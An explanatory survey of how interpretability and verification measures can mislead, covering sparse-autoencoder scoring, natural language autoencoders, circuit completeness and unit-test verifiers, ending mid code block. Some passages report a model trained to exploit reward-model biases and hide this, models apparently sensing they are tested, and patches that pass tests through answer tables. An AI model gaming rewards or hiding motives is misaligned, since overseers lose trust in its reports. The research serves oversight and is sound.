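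Comparing neighbouring features can expose other faults. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this. An expert using it found one feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". The first seemed to cover every such word except "state". Each description looked accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the exception only when reading the two features' texts side by side.

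### Unstable scores and incoherent features

A score that measures a property of a feature should stay about the same when the researcher draws a new sample of texts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) by varying the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, for all four kinds of score and both models they tested. For simulation scoring on one model, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and SAE design for less than 7%.

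Average scores hid much of the problem. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was still the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed best with human ratings.

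Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several draws before comparing SAEs. This helps with random errors but not persistent ones. "Stop" would score well in nearly every draw, and Chen points out that a clue present in every setting adds no variation, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Kim and colleagues looked at features that no description could fit, because the texts that activated them had no coherent pattern. A rule based only on score thresholds classified 58% of these features as "well explained" and only 10% as incoherent. Three experts, working separately, identified between 67% and 87% as incoherent, but they also rejected more good descriptions than the rule did. One of the researchers decided the correct categories with help from a language model, so these figures depend partly on that person's judgment.

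In about two hours, each expert assigned final categories by hand to roughly 100 of the 16,384 features. A classifier trained on their labels categorised the rest. It was much less reliable, with an average F1 across categories of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' labels.

### Predicting activity and explaining its use

These scores all measure whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, not whether the model uses the neuron for the concept described. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates three claims about a sentiment-related feature, each of which needs its own test: that it predicts sentiment, that researchers can use it to steer sentiment, and that the model relies on it to decide sentiment.

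Huang and colleagues tested the last kind of claim with activation patching. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activity with its activity from a prompt about another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had the causal roles implied by their descriptions.

Scores based on activity can also produce false negatives. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6, even though a description of its effect on the output would have been simple and accurate.

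### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to include precision in the score, by using F1 or overlap, or by measuring correlation on uniformly sampled texts. For rare features this takes a lot of text, since thousands of random texts may contain only a few that the description wrongly covers. Gao and colleagues considered precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator. Instead, they described features with short word patterns that a program can check with little compute, but such patterns can't express most of what an English sentence can.

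A less demanding option combines the share of active texts that a description covers with the share of inactive texts that it rejects. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the two, so a description that fails completely on either gets zero. But it uses only four inactive texts per feature, and the description "stop" would get full marks unless one of those four contained the word. As with programs that are rarely correct, a high rejection rate also doesn't guarantee high precision. If a feature is active on one text in 10,000, a description that rejects 99% of inactive texts has a precision of about 1% at most.

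Hard negatives are inactive texts chosen because a faulty description is likely to cover them, such as a text about a bus stop. They reveal overbroad claims with far fewer texts than random sampling does. Huang and colleagues generated theirs from the description, which requires having a language model write the texts and then running the studied model on them to check whether the neuron is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes them from existing text. It uses 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 that activate a similar feature, which roughly doubles the number of inactive texts to judge.

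Results on hard negatives don't estimate precision on ordinary text, because the researcher chose the texts for their difficulty. Texts generated from a description also can't show what it omits. Generating texts about days of the week wouldn't produce the Philadelphia sentence, so Huang and colleagues also searched a corpus for activating texts.

McCann proposes *discrimination scoring* to test for descriptive collision. The researcher finds the eight features whose activity is most similar to the original feature's and, for each one, collects four pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the original feature and the other activates only its neighbour. A judge model reads the description and estimates how likely each text is to activate the original feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher estimate. If "plural nouns" fits both features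 equally well, the score will be about 0.5, the same as guessing.

McCann estimates that the method takes roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score, but did not run it on real descriptions. Eight neighbours with four pairs each make 32 pairs, or 64 texts to judge, so McCann seems to count a detection score as a single judgment. The extra judging would be modest compared with a detection score based on 100 texts, though finding the neighbours and suitable texts also takes work.

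McCann's alternative requires no new judgments. It divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. But it penalises accurate labels when several features represent the same thing, and changing one label to "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty.

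## When a description lets a machine rebuild an activation, are its claims true?

A neuron description scores well if it predicts when the neuron is active. A description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is instead tested on whether the NLA's second model can rebuild the activation from it. A good score shows that the description carries enough information, but most of its specific claims can still be false.

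### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses three copies of one language model:

1. The *target model* reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token. This is a long list of numbers from a single layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model.
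2. The *verbalizer* receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, usually four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation.

The error is the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*, and training reduces its average. Researchers usually report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

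Training starts with Claude reading snippets of text and guessing what a model would be tracking at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a low reconstruction error, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

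The reconstruction error measures whether a description is sufficient to rebuild the activation, and it doesn't depend on whether the description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the initial examples, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. A false claim isn't penalized if the reconstructor ignores it, and it is rewarded if it helps rebuild the activation.

### Invented details

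NLAs often *confabulate*, or invent details. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the target model was processing a couplet about a carrot, and the description incorrectly stated that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the original texts. The descriptions were right about themes more often than about names or quotations. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

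They then tested necessity by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. That makes sense if a related falsehood still carries information. For example, a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty could still help the reconstructor identify the dynasty the text is about.

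The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though training might be expected to remove them if true claims help reconstruction more. The differences were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor only weakly verifies individual claims.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training procedure on three other models, all open, and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions. A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's internal processing, so these percentages don't directly measure how often the descriptions are wrong about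 the model.

### Useful despite the errors

The descriptions from the same four NLAs contained a lot of accurate information. A language model given only these descriptions answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Descriptions have also helped explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model produced any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

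Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude was about to complete the carrot couplet, the description referred to a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered Claude by adding the difference between the two reconstructions to its activation. Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced the intended change.

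In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but included a rule rewarding even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering Claude with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't name the desired output. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

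The most demanding test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a model that scores answers during training, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, NLAs gave no further benefit.

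Anthropic's researchers advise reading descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other means. They trust a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens, and in their tests such claims were more likely to be true. But repetition is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the same verbalizer writes every description and could repeat a mistake.

### Changing one claim at a time

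In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims. The audit used a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model changed only one specific claim in a description, such as a name. If the score fell by more than a set threshold, it depended on that claim.

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a measure of how closely the directions of the two activations match, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This measure is different from FVE. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims affected the score by more than 0.05, and 4% affected it by more than 0.02.

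These figures are lower bounds because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control with topics the activations did encode, the score recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7.5%. The score can also miss a change if the description repeats the same information elsewhere, just as a backup circuit can hide the effect of removing a component.

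The score depended mostly on the general meaning of the text. Paraphrasing a description kept 89% of its score, while masking its content words left only 4%. Many of the specific facts were barely present in the activation. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from an activation, recovered them about a third as accurately as it recovered the general topic. The verbalizer was therefore often stating details that it had little means of getting from the activation.

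The audit needs careful edits. Almost a third of the edits made by the first language model Dingeto tried were invalid, mostly because they also changed surrounding text. These extra changes made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times larger. For the model used for the final figures, 99.3% of edits were valid.

### Private codes

The reconstructor can also rely on a false claim. Suppose a verbalizer writes "market" whenever a story takes place in a forest, and the reconstructor learns to turn "market" into the activation for a forest. The description scores high but misleads anyone who reads it. Dingeto calls this a *private code*.

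To find such codes, Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories made from templates, so the correct answer was always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror and added that she went on to paint. The description scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the only correct detail of the four, lowered the score by 0.01, while changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The activation could not have contained Mia's later activity, because the model had not reached that part of the story.

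Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto checked them by swapping in an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. In the places where codes had appeared, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the score, so the share fell because the new reconstructor hadn't learned the code, not simply because it was worse at reconstruction.

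To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a code in which "market" stands for a forest might survive translation, since the French word for "market" could also stand for a forest. Swapping in a different reconstructor tests for that kind of code directly.

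It is unclear how common private codes are in large NLAs. The clearest examples come from Dingeto's artificial stories, and the audit of the Qwen NLA pointed mainly to missing information instead.

### Making the target model easier to read

Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that affect the score. The verbalizer learned to restructure its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but the separate audit found no improvement.

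Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, changes the target model instead. Developers choose some content that they want to keep readable, such as whether certain words appear in the text. During training, small linear predictors try to read this content from the model's activations, and their errors count towards the model's own training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × predictors' loss

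The weight *w* sets how much readability matters relative to predicting text. The correct answers come from the text itself, so a verbalizer and reconstructor can't replace them with a code.

With artificial stories, new verbalizers trained on RECAP models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. But they still invented later events in the story. In one run, 706 of 800 claims about later events were false.

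The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, 44% of the content words the verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6% without it. Probes did better. Given one true and one false claim, a probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time with RECAP, compared with 82% without it. Dingeto therefore recommends using the description to propose claims and a probe to check them.

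When someone deliberately edited descriptions to be false while keeping their scores high, the reconstruction score gave little indication of the problem, but the probe still detected most of the false claims about the chosen content.

RECAP has several limits:

- It covers only content that developers choose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than it did on an ordinary model.
- Keeping 64 words readable had almost no measurable cost, but keeping 512 readable noticeably worsened the model's text predictions.
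- Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.
- It shows what an activation contains, not what the model uses. Changing the chosen content in the activation barely affected the model's behaviour.

### Information that reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also identify a problem with omissions. A description can rule out some possible activations and earn no reward for it, even if the reconstructor is perfect.

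Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). With no description, the reconstructor might guess "right". Its squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, so the average is 2. Now suppose the reconstructor is given the correct description "horizontal", which rules out up and down. Guessing "right" gives an error of 0 or 4, so the average is still 2, even though the description has halved the number of possibilities.

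This happens because the lowest achievable error depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description. For activations and guesses of length 1, that error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean. Here the mean is zero both with and without the description. Any detail that rules out some activations but leaves the mean unchanged has no effect on the score.

Their solution, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the correct answer is "right", but noise has moved the copy halfway from "right" to "up". Without a description, the best guess lies between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the guess moves towards "right" and the description earns a reward. Training repeats this at many noise levels.

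The table compares Flow-NLAs with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models. Accuracy refers to answers to the questions about the original text.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
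| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation with little change in accuracy, but most claims still lacked support. The new reward doesn't depend on whether claims match the text either, so a useful false claim can still raise it. The argument about means explains why ordinary NLAs might omit information, but not why they invent it, so the reason for the drop in confabulation remains uncertain. Lek and colleagues also note that they ran the models differently, which limits how confidently they can attribute the drop to the new reward.

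### Identifying a state without explaining it

Most of these tests check claims about the text the target model was reading. Safety researchers also want to know what the model is doing with that text, and claims about this are harder to check.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an invented description to show the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. The description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second explains what the state does. If someone replaced the second claim with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, regardless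 of whether the claim was true.

An intervention can test the explanation itself. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as it should if the feature represented the state.

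Anthropic's advice to confirm findings by other means is hardest to follow where NLAs would be most valuable, such as in determining whether a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions suggested this awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. Making prompts more realistic also tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but that state could represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested.

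They propose that NLAs report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and label an explanation a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the evidence should be. They also suggest treating the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing.

To make the interventions easier, Šekrst and Geld would reuse the method from the rhyming experiment. A researcher edits one explanatory claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two activations and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This can refute many bad explanations but can't always single out the right one. They say the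 experiment with odd and even numbers shows that the state influences the answer, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output.

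## When a circuit reproduces a behaviour, has the whole mechanism been found?

A researcher who names a circuit claims to know which components and connections carry out a behaviour. The usual evidence is that the circuit still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled, which shows it is sufficient. But the model may have other components that do the same job, and the circuit may include some that do nothing.

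### Patching in both directions

*Interpretability in the Wild* examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Activation patching can show which of the model's components matter for this task. The *clean run* uses the original sentence, and the *corrupted run* uses a version in which neither name is repeated. For example, if "Alice" replaces the second "John", nothing in the sentence favours "Mary" over "John".

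*Denoising* tests sufficiency by putting a component's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run. *Noising* tests necessity by putting the component's activity from the corrupted run into the clean run.

Both tests also work on a whole circuit. A researcher tests sufficiency by corrupting everything outside the circuit, and necessity by corrupting only the circuit.

### When either component is enough, and when both are needed

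The two tests can disagree, depending on how components combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three cases, named after parts of electronic circuits. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the output. An AND gate needs both. In an ADDER gate, each component adds its own contribution. The table shows the output of their toy models, which have two components, A and B.

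| Gate | Both intact | Only A corrupted | Both corrupted | Only A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model has an OR gate, so that either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce an output of 1, and a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A. The circuit passes the sufficiency test because A alone gives the same output as the full model. But if the researcher removes A from the full model, B still produces the output, so the necessity test shows that the circuit is incomplete.

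With an AND gate, the results are reversed. A alone gives 0, so the sufficiency test shows that something is missing. The necessity test doesn't, because removing A changes the model's output from 1 to 0, just as it would if A were the whole mechanism.

Neither test detects padding, such as an idle component included alongside A and B. The researcher would have to remove that component by itself.

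### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* states these three criteria as formulas. *F*(*C*) is the performance of circuit *C* when everything outside it is knocked out, and *F*(*M*) is the performance of the full model. *C* \ *K* is *C* without the components in a set *K*.

- *Faithfulness* requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
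- *Completeness* requires |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| to be small for every set *K* of the circuit's components. The circuit and the model should respond in the same way to the same damage.
- *Minimality* requires that, for every component *v*, there is some set *K* of other components in the circuit for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large. In other words, each part must matter at least when certain others are gone.

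For the OR gate, a circuit with only A is faithful but incomplete. Removing A makes the circuit output 0, but the full model still outputs 1 because its other input is still on.

*Interpretability in the Wild* found a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. It measured performance as the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The gap was 3.56 for the full model and 87% of that for the circuit.

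When the researchers knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to their circuit.

They also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was within 0.46. Someone who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to include the backup heads and might have preferred the smaller circuit.

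Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. When they removed random sets or whole groups of similar heads, only the larger circuit looked complete. They then built sets one component at a time, choosing each to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. This search found large differences for both circuits, reaching 3.09 for the larger one, or 87% of the model's original performance. The earlier tests covered too few sets to find these failures.

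### Why searches miss backups

Researchers now often find circuits with automated searches, most of which use noising. In a common version, the program corrupts one connection at a time in the clean run and discards it if the output barely changes.

In an OR gate with inputs A and B, corrupting A has no effect while B is intact, so the search discards A. With A gone, corrupting B breaks the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept only A. Some faster methods estimate the effect of each connection with all the others intact, so they miss both inputs.

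Chen and colleagues show that noising can recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that denoising can do the reverse, and that either can recover complete ADDER gates. They therefore run both. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must keep about the same number of connections, or some ADDER connections will be put in the wrong group.

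They tested this approach on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. Repeated searches also gave more consistent results. Most of the OR gates they examined joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

But the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better than existing ones. A faithfulness score doesn't rise when a method finds a second component that can do the same job, so it can't measure their method's main improvement.

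### Different circuits for the same computation

A circuit that passes both sufficiency and necessity tests may still be one of many that would pass. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, where the model has to predict D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C".

They ran an automated search for circuits in five models from Pythia, a family of small open models. For each model, they searched separately with words from each of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and with a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times, with new data each time, which gave 75 circuits.

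Most of these circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the kind of words used to find it. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

Yet the circuits looked very different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared, on average, only 39% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 37%. A researcher who compared one circuit from each band might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

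To test this, the researchers took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised for one band, they should have helped mainly that band. Instead, they helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much, depending on the model. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three repeated searches. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

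This probably happens because the models have redundant routes, and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

Their tests could detect real differences between circuits: when they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, the same procedure found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. But it could not detect specialisation in individual features or word positions. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while those found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the rarer-word circuits being larger.

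### Testing more than the circuit contains

The same study found that *source-level* evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, overstates how well they perform. One component can send its output to many others, and a circuit may include only one of those connections. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one connection in the circuit, while *edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit and corrupts the rest.

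Source-level evaluation tests a larger circuit than the one the researcher proposed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this method raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It can produce a false positive, in which a circuit that fails by itself passes because of connections it doesn't include.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict tests to six circuits. Two came from models built to contain a known circuit, and the other four had been discovered in trained models.

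- *Equivalence* asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- *Independence* asks whether removing the circuit leaves a model whose performance is statistically unrelated to the original's. If the two are still related, something relevant remains outside the circuit.
- *Minimality* asks whether removing each connection matters more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

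| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation (docstring) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year (greater-than) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Identifying the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits were incomplete, and they were also far from minimal. The researchers could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

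Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they were far from arbitrary. A circuit can include much of a mechanism and still fail a test of whether it contains the whole mechanism and nothing else.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with necessity tests. For the same two circuits, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activity with that from a similar sentence, but not when they set it to zero. How necessary a circuit appears can therefore depend on how researchers corrupt it.

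### Good on average, wrong on a kiss

Average scores can also hide inputs on which a circuit fails. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three of these circuits perform worst. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They measured how far the circuit's predicted probabilities were from the model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

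| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |

The indirect-object circuit failed most badly on sentences in which someone gave a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in these contexts. If so, the circuit omits part of the mechanism, which is easy to miss when looking only at the average. The dataset had just eight objects, so there may be other failures it couldn't reveal.

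The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Yet this circuit could lose half its connections, so a circuit can be fairly reliable in the worst case and still contain many unnecessary connections.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test was harsher than the original evaluations in one respect, because it allowed the corrupted sentence to have a different object and place, while the original data changed only the names.

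Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many random samples a researcher needs to make a claim about a range of inputs. With 59 independent samples, one can be 95% confident that the largest divergence observed is at least as large as the divergence on 95% of inputs. This matches the 3/*n* rule for programs, since 3/59 is about 5%. They found that about 31,000 samples are enough for a close bound that covers 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence.

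These are statistical guarantees of sufficiency, with the same limits as the rule for programs. They don't show that a circuit is complete or minimal.

### Is an incomplete account still useful?

Some alignment researchers argue that interpretability is valuable mainly when it can guarantee that nothing was missed. In their view, a tool that checks only part of a model does little to make alignment easier, because developers can't safely optimise against it. Even if nobody trains the model on the tool's verdicts, developers who keep trying new designs until the tool shows no problems may end up with a design whose problems it doesn't detect. These researchers consider partial methods useful mainly as a step towards more complete ones.

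How serious this is depends on how developers arrive at each new design. Suppose half of all designs are dangerous, and the tool flags 80% of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. Then one in six of the designs that pass is dangerous, which is much better than the one in two without the tool. That share stays the same if developers keep drawing new designs independently until one passes, as it does when sampling programs. But if they keep adjusting the same dangerous design until the warnings stop, every design they accept could be dangerous.

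*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that partial findings are useful. It accepts that highly reliable safeguards may be unachievable and recommends combining many imperfect ones. Interpretability can help because its errors may differ from those of tests of behaviour alone. The aim is to improve the chance of catching a misaligned model and to make deception riskier for it.

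For example, suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses half. If their errors are independent, only 10% of dangerous models escape both. If the internal check misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. The case for partial findings therefore depends on how much the errors overlap, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

An incomplete circuit can also lead to useful discoveries. The indirect-object circuit finds the answer partly by detecting which name appears twice. The researchers who found it therefore predicted that repeating the other name as well would confuse the model. When they added a sentence repeating that name, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

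Knowing part of the mechanism was enough to get that prediction right. It would not be enough to establish that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its overseers, because a single omission could make that claim false.

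## How often do test suites accept wrong programs?

A unit-test suite shows that a program works on certain inputs, much as a faithfulness score shows that a circuit works on certain prompts. Developers use test suites to reward models in training and to rank them on leaderboards. In recent audits, the share of accepted programs judged wrong ranged from under 1% to over 40%, and much of that variation comes from how the auditors decided that a program was wrong.

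### How developers build a test verifier

For a short function, the verifier needs only a set of inputs and the correct output for each.

Repairs to real software take more work. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that starts from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It looks for a bug report, called an *issue*, that a developer has already resolved. It then builds the verifier in four steps:

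1. Split the developer's change into a fix patch and a test patch. (A patch is a set of edits to files.)
2. Restore the project to its state before the fix.
3. Apply only the test patch and run the tests, which must fail.
4. Apply the fix patch as well and run the tests again, which must now pass.

Developers call tests that fail before a fix and pass after it *fail-to-pass* tests. They also run *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it. The model sees the issue and the code, but not the tests.

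This procedure runs the tests on only two programs, the original code and the official fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that the procedure shows a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix will earn it or that only correct fixes will.

### Three ways a wrong program passes

Some programs fail only on inputs that nobody tested, as `largest` does on lists of negative numbers. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, found an example in Django, a Python framework for websites. The code has to pass a database password to another program as a string, so a correct fix converts the password first. The official test used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 wrong patches that skipped the conversion passed.

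Tests can also stick so closely to one example that a program can pass while handling little else. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, describes a task that required a program to draw random samples from various distributions. The verifier tested only the standard normal distribution, so it accepted a program that was wrong for skewed distributions. In another task, a wrong patch passed because it contained a table of answers to the 16 test queries. In a third, a patch passed with a new security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments used in the tests.

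Other programs produce the requested result but also change something that no test checks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a patch for pandas, a data-analysis library, that passed every test but made the code ignore an argument that had worked before.

Agents that operate software can also make unwanted changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) edited correct runs from two agent benchmarks and tested whether the verifiers still accepted them. Some of AppWorld's checks didn't count records, so a run could create an extra one and still pass. WorkArena recorded changes to form fields with a flag that could disappear. The audit confirmed no false positives among edits that left out required work or entered wrong values. The researchers wrote the edits by hand, so these results don't show how often real agents make unwanted changes.

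### A filter that escapes too much

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fix bugs and to write tests for them. One task was to add a filter called `escapeseq` to Django. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page, so `<p>` becomes `&lt;p&gt;` and the reader sees the characters instead of a new paragraph. The filter should escape every string in a list except those a programmer marked as safe.

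Suppose a model submits this:

```
def escapeseq(value):
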